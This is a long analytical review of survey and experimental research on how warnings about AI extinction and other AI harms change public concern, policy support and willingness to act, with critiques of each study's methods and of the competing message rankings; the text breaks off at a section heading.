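Showing people a warning and measuring what changes is more informative than asking them why they disagree with it. Most experiments on AI catastrophe find that warnings raise people's estimates of the danger, usually by a small amount. It is harder to tell how much of the change the warning caused and whether any of it lasts.

### Extinction headlines

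*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, which consisted of three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would not differ in style.

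The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which is 6% to 7% of the scale's range. Ratings on a second scale in the third experiment, from 1 to 10, rose by 0.31 points, only 3% of the range. That increase was too small to distinguish from chance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

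Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. It isn't clear how participants understood this, because someone can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to. The researchers noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the consistent effect was on answers to the original, vaguer question. None of the three questions measures how worried people are. The researchers also measured willingness to sign a petition and support for AI policies, but the article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact, so its main finding is about belief rather than action.

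### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI is doing now, as critics of extinction warnings often say. The paper *AI and the falling sky* argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate problems, such as how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American in 2023.

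If this "distraction hypothesis" is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms as less serious than the control group does. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference on the border of statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, and the figures Hoes and Gilardi report make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The first experiment also leaned against the hypothesis, because the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five, though this result was weaker in the third.

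The hypothesis therefore has little support as a claim about individual readers, who seem able to worry about two things at once. But critics are often making a claim about institutions. Newspapers have limited pages and parliamentary committees have limited hearings, so covering extinction leaves less room for issues such as biased hiring software. Experiments on readers can't test that claim. Testing it would require comparing how newspapers, legislators or funders divided their attention before and after extinction became a popular subject.

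### Longer and more urgent warnings

Some evidence suggests that a fuller explanation does more, up to a point, than five headlines that take a minute or two to read. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues gave people one sentence warning that AI would bring many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read it and 58% among those who read no message.

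A larger American experiment in May 2024 replaced the sentence with a 405-word mock news article about everyday risks, such as surveillance and errors by AI systems. Compared with a control group that read only a definition of AI, people who read the article expected AI's effects on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life to be 0.80 points worse on a seven-point scale. Their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. A matching article about AI's benefits made people 0.40 points more hopeful but did not reduce their support for regulation.

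An effect of 0.80 points is large for this kind of research, but the article's length may not explain it. The article described harms to schools and hospitals, and the researchers then asked about both. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which left 877 people in the warning group and 1,330 in the control group. If the groups started at the same size, about a third of the people assigned to the warning are missing from the results, and those who remained were probably more attentive or more interested.

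Beyond a page or so, extra length seems to add little. In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used the last digit of his blog readers' birth dates to assign them one of four essays about AI risk or a placebo essay on whether the universe is a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of the AI risk essays, estimated that his was about a fifth as long as the others, but Alexander found no significant difference between the four essays' effects. His readers were unusual in that only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk, so most of the detail in the longer essays may have been familiar to them.

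Another way to strengthen a warning is to move the predicted date closer. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts with different arrival dates for "transformative AI", ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. The study was about jobs, not catastrophe, but it is some evidence against the theory that people dismiss AI mainly because it seems far away.

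### What happens when a warning includes the objections

Careful writers who warn of catastrophe usually list the best objections too, which may weaken the warning more than it seems to. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes an informal poll by Katja Grace, who co-led the large survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young. They questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

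AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the arguments with their counterarguments. One argument, which compares AI to a second species, is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to those of humans would dominate humans. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

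When the counterarguments were included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. A split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be chance, but the two versions ran in different rounds and participants were not randomly assigned to them, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the change in results.

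Lowering an estimate after reading a warning can be reasonable. A person who has vaguely heard that AI might kill everyone may assume that experts have an overwhelming argument. If she then reads a four-line argument followed by two decent objections and no reply, she learns that the case is weaker than she thought. A commenter on the poll suggested answering each objection, which would test whether the objections or the lack of a reply lowered the estimates. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on political messages, the balanced statement still raised support for political intervention, though by less than the pessimistic one. So mentioning the other side probably weakens a warning's effect more reliably than it reverses it.

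Even without counterarguments, the effect was tiny. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. If these percentages refer to all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

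Grace and Young also included a text that they introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that it rated well because it was a good argument about music. Either way, a high rating for "compelling" is poor evidence that a message has persuaded anyone. One participant gave an argument four out of five but cut his or her estimate from 26% to zero.

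The argument from expert opinion performed worst. It told participants that typical experts put the risk at roughly 0.4% to 5%, while the participants' own median estimate was 11%. The experts' lower estimates may have reassured many of them, so the result doesn't show that people ignore experts.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing AI's power, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI as a rival agent with its own goals ranked lower. This fits the polls in which more Americans fear misuse than autonomous AI. But with only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

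### Asking people before and after

The largest reported effects of catastrophe warnings come from studies that had no control group. In one of the earliest, the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% (*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 2023).

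The group also asked people to list the three most likely causes of extinction, and counted a warning as effective if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. By this measure, an average of 40% became more aware. The measure is close to a comprehension test, since participants had just read or watched an item about AI causing extinction. Even so, about 60% did not move AI up their lists.

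Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a test of seven more media items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Items from the *Economist* and CNN did best and two from Fox News did worst, which the group attributes partly to participants' lower trust in Fox. The items also differed in content, speaker and format, so trust is only one possible explanation. Longer articles tended to raise awareness more, but the group tested too few to be confident of this.

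A public event offers far more explanation than a news item. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

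Of the roughly 180 people who attended the event, 89 completed surveys before and after it. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) chose the same answer both times. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

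| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The Bayesian account predicts this, because an argument someone has already considered should not move them again. The pattern also fits Field's small experiment, which found no reliable change among AI experts. In Alexander's experiment, the less familiar readers became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for all readers, though that gap could be chance. Kestin and Soares, however, asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded that they had known less than they thought, which would create part of the pattern.

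There are stronger reasons for caution. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book, so they were unlike the general public, and 93% of them agreed before it began that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin moderated the conversation he was studying. They acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people may have felt social pressure to raise their estimates.

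They may also give a false impression of certainty by reporting a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. The ratio measures how much better the data fit a 29 in 35 chance that someone who changed their answer would raise it than an even chance. The 29 in 35 figure is the share who actually raised their answer, and choosing it to match the data makes the ratio as large as possible. By the same method, two experts who both lowered their answers would yield a ratio of 4 to 1. The rise was probably not random, but the ratio would be the same if people had raised their answers out of politeness rather than because they were persuaded.

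The two-sided event at Harvard raised estimates, while Grace and Young's two-sided texts lowered them. This may be because Soares could answer each objection on the spot at Harvard. But the audiences were so different that the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

In a pilot study, Wilson, who advocates public outreach on AI risk, gave 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read, then asked how the reading had affected their concern. Some 79% said they had become more concerned. Wilson concludes that this confirms that concern is easy to influence, although he did not measure participants' concern before they read the texts.

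When participants say a text made them more concerned, that doesn't show that it did, because people are bad at reporting how much a text has changed them. Someone who was already worried may answer "more concerned" to show that she agrees. That answer is easy to give, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson also cites a "medium" effect size of 0.228 as evidence of a shift in concern, but that statistic measures how far the four texts differed from one another. It would be zero if all four had the same average effect, however large or small. A story about gradual loss of control had the highest average, but chance could explain the margin.

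### Politeness and answer scales

Demand effects are a particular risk when people answer the same question twice with a warning in between, because giving the same answer again can feel like telling the researcher that the experiment failed. A control group helps only if its members feel a similar pressure. Control groups that read no headlines, or that read an essay about simulated universes, have little reason to think anyone expects them to become more afraid of AI.

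Alexander tried to reduce demand effects by questioning only half his participants beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise. The two halves gave similar answers afterwards, which is reassuring about that kind of demand effect. But a commenter pointed out that readers might still be agreeing with an essay out of courtesy, particularly when a writer they liked had sent it to them.

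Better evidence comes from outside AI. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated several standard survey experiments and told some participants what the researchers hoped to find. This made little difference to the results, even when they offered money for the expected answer. But anonymous online participants may not care much about pleasing researchers, so the finding may not apply to a live audience that has just applauded the speaker, or to friends and relatives.

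The answer scale can matter as much as the message. Grace and Young let participants type a number, move a slider or press a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. At Harvard, participants chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who moved from 39% to 41% would have crossed into the next range and counted as a rise of 20 points.

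These differences make it risky to compare effects across studies, but odds allow a rough comparison of the three that asked for probabilities. If one person made the average change, the Observatory's rise from 13.5% to 20.3% would correspond to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The ratio would be 1.3 for the Harvard rise and less than 1.1 for Grace and Young's. All three are smaller than the 1.8 implied by the AI dialogues with conspiracy believers, and a good deal of the two larger rises may come from participants answering politely without changing their minds.

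### Whether the effect lasts

Almost all these studies measured people's views only minutes after the warning. The exception is Alexander, who surveyed his readers again a month later and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained. Every group that had read an AI essay was still more concerned than the placebo group. But only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. This dropout would exaggerate the lasting effect if the people who left the AI groups were less convinced than those who left the placebo group.

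Evidence from related subjects is mixed on whether such effects last. After two months, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect from their political messages, while the AI dialogues in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) still had an effect. Alexander's essays resemble the dialogues more than the political messages, because they gave readers reasons to think about for an hour or so rather than a few lines from a campaign. Perhaps people keep a conclusion longer when they can remember why they reached it. But only the dialogues answered each person's own doubts, and nobody has tested which of these features makes concern about AI last.

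Outside an experiment, people hear warnings repeatedly, which could make up for the fading effect of each one. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked American participants at intervals to name three possible causes of human extinction, without mentioning AI. About 7% included AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 24% did in a later survey. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and the rise could reflect people's experience of chatbots as much as campaigners' warnings. Single-exposure experiments can't show whether a warning that moves a reader slightly for a month would have a larger effect after she has heard several others, or no effect because she has already heard them.

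The main experiments compare as follows.

| Study | Warning | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five extinction headlines | 10,800 in the US and Britain, across all groups | Group that read no headlines | Perceived capability to cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a 1–5 scale |
| Mock news article, May 2024 | 405 words on everyday risks | 877 Americans | 1,330 who read a definition | Expected effects of AI worse by 0.80 on a 1–7 scale |
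| Slate Star Codex | One of four essays | 3,627 blog readers, across all groups | Earlier answers and a placebo essay | Concern up 0.5 on a 1–10 scale, with two-thirds left after a month |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | 500 Americans in the main round | Earlier answers and an argument about music | Estimated risk up about 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | News article or video | 500 Americans and Dutch people | Earlier answers only | Estimated risk up 6.8 points |
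| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | News article or video | 350 Americans | Earlier answers only | Concern up 0.7 to 1.5 on a 0–10 scale |
| Kestin and Soares | One-hour public event | 89 attendees | Earlier answers only | Estimated risk up 6 points |
| Wilson | Three-minute text | 100 Americans | None | 79% said they were more concerned |

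## Experiments that compare extinction with jobs, children and other harms

Campaigners who get little response to warnings about extinction can talk about other harms instead, such as lost jobs or the electricity that data centres use. Several organisations have tested which harm moves people most, and their rankings conflict. In one British survey from early 2026, only 6% of people picked AI's use of electricity and other resources as its most important drawback. In a British trial from about the same time, however, environmental harm was more strongly linked to willingness to act than any other subject. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

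### Picking the most compelling message

Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that psychological barriers limit concern about extinction, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

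A message scored above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also scored well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and those about existential risk had the lowest.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly, and choosing the messages at random makes the comparison fair. But the researchers didn't assign people to different themes or include a control group, so the test can't show that any message made anyone more worried. Every question produced one "most" and one "least", so some messages had to score below zero even if all 18 were alarming. A message about extinction may also seem far-fetched next to one about jobs but still worry someone who reads it alone.

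The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people can find a message compelling without doing either. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Each theme's result also depends on only three messages. In one of the mental health messages, a user said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message did badly enough to pull down the whole theme's result, while the other two averaged about zero. A single badly worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's result in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

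The paper describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. The score for weapons of mass destruction also fits poorly with the paper's view that people respond to harms they know from daily life, since few Americans have any experience of such weapons, which could kill millions. The extinction messages may have put people off because they involved AI acting on its own or because they claimed that everyone would die. The test cannot separate these two explanations.

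Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take existential risk seriously, so they have no obvious reason to make it look unpopular. But they have a professional interest in concluding that better messaging would mobilise the public.

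### Which harms make people willing to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested how arguments about AI's harms affect people's willingness to act. In its preregistered randomised trial, dated March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about these harms. The 11 arguments covered subjects such as surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants AI safety groups to change their message, gives four of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

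The lab's own account, in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), ranks the harms in the same order but omits the scores. Neither article explains how the lab calculated the index, so extinction's score of 14 is hard to interpret, but it isn't the percentage of people who were willing to act after reading about extinction. The environment's score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the other harms against it. If so, extinction had about a seventh of the environment's effect.

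An index that gives only relative scores cannot show whether this difference is large or trivial. Suppose that reading about the environment raised willingness to act by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Reading about extinction would then have raised it by 0.07, and a campaigner would be right to talk about the environment instead. If reading about the environment had raised it by only 0.05, neither message would have had much effect.

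The trial also can't rank the harms precisely, because small differences between them could be due to chance. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each one. Two arguments would then need to differ in effect by about 0.16 standard deviations for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Warnings about AI often have effects of about that size, so the order in the middle of the list might change if the lab repeated the trial.

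The lab calls environmental impacts the "strongest predictor" of willingness to act. This could mean that reading about the environment made people more willing to act, or only that people who worry about the environment tend to be more willing. Such a correlation would be much weaker evidence, because people who care about the environment may be more used to signing petitions and joining protests, and would then seem easier to mobilise whatever they had read.

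By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with the 3% who signed one in Battiston and colleagues' experiment on political messages. The essay presents this as proof that the findings were not hypothetical. But the figure covers participants who had read about every kind of harm, so it doesn't show that the environmental argument produced more signatures than the extinction one. Without a control group's figure, it also doesn't show how many people would have signed anyway.

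According to the essay, three features turned concern into action: anger, harm that is happening now, and concern for other people, especially those we feel responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, although most extinction warnings rely on fear and anxiety. Because the lab randomly assigned arguments but not anger, the angry participants may have been politically active people who would have been willing to act after reading almost anything.

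Job losses seem to have all three features, since they make people angry, are already happening and affect others. Yet they scored only a little over half as much as the environment. Part of the reason may be the belief that workers should retrain, which came up in Trippenbach's focus groups. People may also find it easier to imagine opposing a data centre, which needs planning permission from local officials, than opposing a general change in the labour market.

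The lab has some stake in the result. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent funder. The fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups working on data centres and AI, and the article in Waging Nonviolence urges other funders to do the same. Preregistration makes it harder for such interests to affect the analysis, but the lab still chose which findings to publicise and how to describe them.

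### Why the rankings differ

The two studies agree about extinction, and their other results differ less than they seem to. Jobs did better than extinction in both. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so the environment could not have come first in their study. The British trial did not cover children's use of AI companions, which the essay's writer expects to be among the most mobilising subjects.

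Harms rank very differently in surveys of worry. In *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications, asked 2,004 British adults which of six drawbacks of AI was the most important. The most common answer (24%) was that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do "large-scale or irreversible harm in ways we cannot predict". Fraud and abuse came second (22%), followed by middle-income jobs (15%). Electricity and other resources came last (6%).

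Other research by Social Change Lab also suggests that the harm that worries people most may not be the one they would protest about. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports the lab's finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In the lab's own trial, however, willingness to act was most closely linked to the environment. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes the same concern about autonomous weapons and concludes that they are the most likely cause of protest, but that doesn't follow from the concern alone.

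| Research | What the ranking is based on | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling messages | Jobs | Existential risk |
| Social Change Lab's trial | Willingness to act | Environmental harms | Extinction |
| Teneo | Most important drawback of AI | Unpredictable large-scale harm | Electricity and other resources |
| Social Change Lab, reported by Transformer | Seeing AI as a threat | Autonomous weapons | Not reported |

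The same person can reasonably rank these harms in different ways. A woman might think that an uncontrollable AI would be the worst outcome, find a message about her son's job prospects more compelling, and sign a petition only against the data centre near her house. If a campaigner asks her which harm "matters most", her answer will depend on how the question is worded.

### Loss of control without extinction

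Most experiments combine several ideas in the extinction message. Social Change Lab's trial used one that combined superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with the death of everyone. Readers might doubt that such a system is possible, accept that it is but doubt that it would kill people, or believe both claims and see nothing they could do. A low score for the message doesn't show which of these reactions was responsible, and it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a more modest warning about misalignment.

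In a survey by the consultancy Teneo, the most popular drawback of AI described large-scale harm that people cannot predict or reverse, without mentioning extinction or superintelligence. Fraud was so close behind that chance could explain the gap. When Teneo asked 102 British members of Parliament which argument against AI would most persuade MPs, 31% chose fraud and abuse, 29% chose unpredictable harm and 17% chose jobs.

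This suggests that the public's lack of response to extinction may not extend to loss of control in general. But the description also included a complaint that regulation was too slow, and some people may have chosen it for that reason. Respondents also chose from a list and did not read a warning, so the survey can't show whether a warning about loss of control would make anyone more worried.

Surveys of concern about losing control of AI are hard to compare. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey among the polls in which this concern held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years and attributes the drop to the same foundation. The two results probably come from different questions, since "loss of control" could mean anything from a faulty chatbot to the end of human government.

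A proper test would give one group a warning about an AI system that ignores its instructions, a second group the same warning with a large but survivable disaster added, and a third group the same warning with extinction added. If concern were lower only in the third group, the word "extinction" would be the problem. If none of the warnings raised concern, campaigners would need to look at the idea of misalignment for the problem.

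### What an environmental message changes

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a more detailed test of the environmental argument, a preregistered experiment in the United States with 2,142 people. Some read a short text about how AI can save energy, mainly in buildings. Others read about the electricity AI consumes and the carbon it emits, and a control group read nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, but the source made almost no difference.

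Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how the negative text changed their average answers compared with the control group.

| Question | Change |
|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | −10.5 |
| Will AI be good for your own life? | −5.7 |
| Would you support more environmental regulation of AI companies? | +5.4 |

The effect on beliefs about the environment was large, at about 15% of the scale. Support for regulation changed by less than 3% of the scale, perhaps partly because it was already fairly high, at 42 in the control group. That change was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted its direction, but it would be borderline on the more usual two-sided test. The effect on people's expectations for their own lives disappeared when the researchers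 left out control variables such as age and previous use of AI.

Both texts also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants had not thought about how AI could both waste energy and save it. This may help explain why the environmental argument did well in the British trial. Most people have already heard that AI could take jobs or end the world, but an argument about electricity and water may still be new to them. If so, its advantage should shrink as campaigns against data centres make it familiar.

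### When opponents reply

All these studies showed people warnings without rebuttals, but in public debate companies and politicians respond. Political scientists call this competitive framing, where a frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested it in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). In one experiment, people considered a proposal to limit a city's growth. An argument about protecting open space raised support, and one about the cost of housing lowered it. When people read two equally strong arguments on opposite sides, the effects largely cancelled.

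An argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. A weak argument did little against a strong one and sometimes helped the other side, perhaps because it made the opposing case look better. Campaigners therefore need to know how well a message works both alone and against the best available reply.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on political messages about AI, an optimistic reply appeared to cancel part of the effect of a pessimistic statement. The pessimistic statement alone raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one alone lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement raised support by 4.0 points, close to the 4.1 expected from adding the two effects together. The close match may be luck, since each figure has its own margin of error.

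The consultancy Teneo tested some arguments for AI that might be made in reply. Besides asking about AI's drawbacks, it randomly assigned people to read one of five arguments, each about 150 words long, or none. It then asked whether they supported the increasing use of AI in Britain.

| Argument for AI | Support |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% |
| It will improve public services | 56% |
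| It will make everyday life easier | 52% |
| It will make Britain a global success | 48% |
| It will make people better off | 46% |
| It can be developed safely | 45% |

Only the argument about public services produced a statistically significant increase. People who liked that argument mostly mentioned practical improvements in the National Health Service, such as shorter waiting times. The argument about everyday life may work nearly as well, because with about 330 people per group, chance could easily explain the gap between 56% and 52%. Teneo's conclusion that only one argument really changed minds is therefore too strong.

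Readers found the argument that AI can be developed safely highly believable and relevant, but it had no effect on support. Teneo points out that asking people which arguments they agree with would therefore have been misleading. Trippenbach's test has the same problem because it measured which messages people said they found compelling.

But a reassuring argument may reassure people only after they have read a warning. Teneo showed each argument alone, so many participants may have had no fear to calm. The same text might cancel much of a warning's effect among people who had just read about extinction, but Teneo didn't test this. It also didn't test whether the promise of shorter waiting times would still persuade people after they read a reply about patients' data or misdiagnosis.

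Harms also differ in how easily companies can answer them. A company can promise to pay for its electricity or use less water. In early 2026 Anthropic pledged to cover the extra energy costs its data centres create, and most large technology companies made a similar promise, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. A company has more trouble proving that a future system will not escape human control, though it can dismiss the danger as speculation. So the environmental argument might do well in an experiment where no company replies, but lose much of its advantage in a long campaign.

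### Whether worry about one harm carries over to others

Campaigners who mainly fear misaligned AI want rules on dangerous models, such as safety tests before release. The case for campaigning on jobs or data centres instead depends on this leading the public to demand those rules, and the experiments above barely test whether it would. People may demand only retraining schemes and limits on construction.

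Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about jobs or children to make AI more important to voters and create demand for wider measures. They argue that most people see AI as part of a system that makes their lives less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Distrust of AI companies is one way the concern might spread. A parent who decides that a company was careless with her child's safety may also want someone to check its other products.

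The argument also allows the opposite conclusion. If people mainly want security, they may be satisfied with measures that make them feel secure. A worker who fears for her job might prefer a tax on automation to a law on testing models, and might lose interest in AI once she has a pension.

The worse the extinction message performs, the less concern about other harms needs to carry over to rules on dangerous models. Suppose that Social Change Lab's scores are proportional to each argument's effect, and that everyone moved by the extinction argument wants those rules. An environmental argument would then do more for the rules than the extinction argument if over 14% of its effect carried over to them. An argument about jobs would need over 24%. If these assumptions are right, even modest carry-over would favour arguing about the environment or jobs instead of extinction.

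The best experimental evidence comes from Brodeur and colleagues. Their negative text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, though this change was only 36% as large as the change in beliefs about the environment. The positive text, which was mostly about energy-saving buildings, made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. The researchers infer that people tend to group different AI technologies together. This grouping is loose, though, because the positive text did not improve opinions of AI's effect on humanity.

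These results concern general opinions of AI and willingness to buy it. The only new regulation they covered was environmental, so they don't show whether the negative text would raise support for testing dangerous models. Carry-over to support for testing may also be weaker than carry-over to general opinions, just as the direct effect was weaker on support for environmental regulation than on belief.

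Some people already combine these causes. Transformer describes a London march in February 2026 that drew about 300 people at its peak, including artists, environmentalists and people who feared extinction. Organisers said they disagreed about much but all wanted AI development to slow down. The march shows that committed protesters can share a demand. But most of them probably arrived with their own reasons, so it isn't evidence that worrying about data centres led anyone to worry about misalignment.

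Campaigns against data centres have mostly won rules about the centres themselves. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, opponents defeated a site planned by Meta, and the national government later restricted the largest centres to two locations. In Uruguay, Google reduced the size of a project and gave up water cooling. Waging Nonviolence presents both as victories, and they were for people worried about land and water, but neither stopped the companies from training more dangerous models elsewhere. A moratorium across a large country could slow AI development by limiting computing power, even if public opinion about misalignment stayed the same.

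A law passed in response to one harm can later be extended to others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. Her case helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which ministers later extended to AI chatbots. The essay argues that protecting children and controlling dangerous models require some of the same measures, such as testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, but acknowledges that this overlap is its least proven claim.

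The example supports a narrower conclusion than he needs. The act expanded to cover another kind of harm to internet users, which is a smaller step than going from children's safety to misaligned AI. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from advanced models in the same session, but the governor had vetoed a stronger version of the second law the year before, so catastrophic risk was already on the legislature's agenda. The essay also selects laws that expanded and omits the many that stayed narrow.

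Social Change Lab may already have the data for a better test. Its participants read about different harms, but the petition was about AI regulation in general. If those who read about environmental harm signed more often than those who read nothing, their concern must have carried over at least to general regulation. A further experiment could offer separate petitions on data centres, jobs and the testing of dangerous models, and count the signatures on each. It would also need to ask people to rank AI against other issues, because large majorities already support safety rules for powerful models. An argument about jobs can hardly add much to that support, but it could still make voters care more about whether the rules pass.

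## From belief to policy support, priority and action

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are barely more likely than others to name it as one of their top two issues. In the poll that Jain describes, of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction was likely and 6% named AI as a top-two issue. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Chance or rounding could explain the difference.

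If expecting extinction affected priority only as much as this comparison suggests, persuading every other voter to expect it would raise AI's share from 6% to about 7%. But the comparison can't show cause. For example, voters who expect extinction may have more urgent problems of their own to put first.

Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Each voter could name only two of 20 issues, so the average issue would get 10%. A person can care a good deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care ahead of it. In another poll, reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. In *AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

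Voters may also think of their worries about AI as part of another issue. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), they see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, in which a system rigged for the elite uses new technology against them. Someone who fears losing her job to AI might therefore tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy. This can't explain why people who expect extinction rank AI so low, because that worry doesn't fit under another issue.

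### Competing worries

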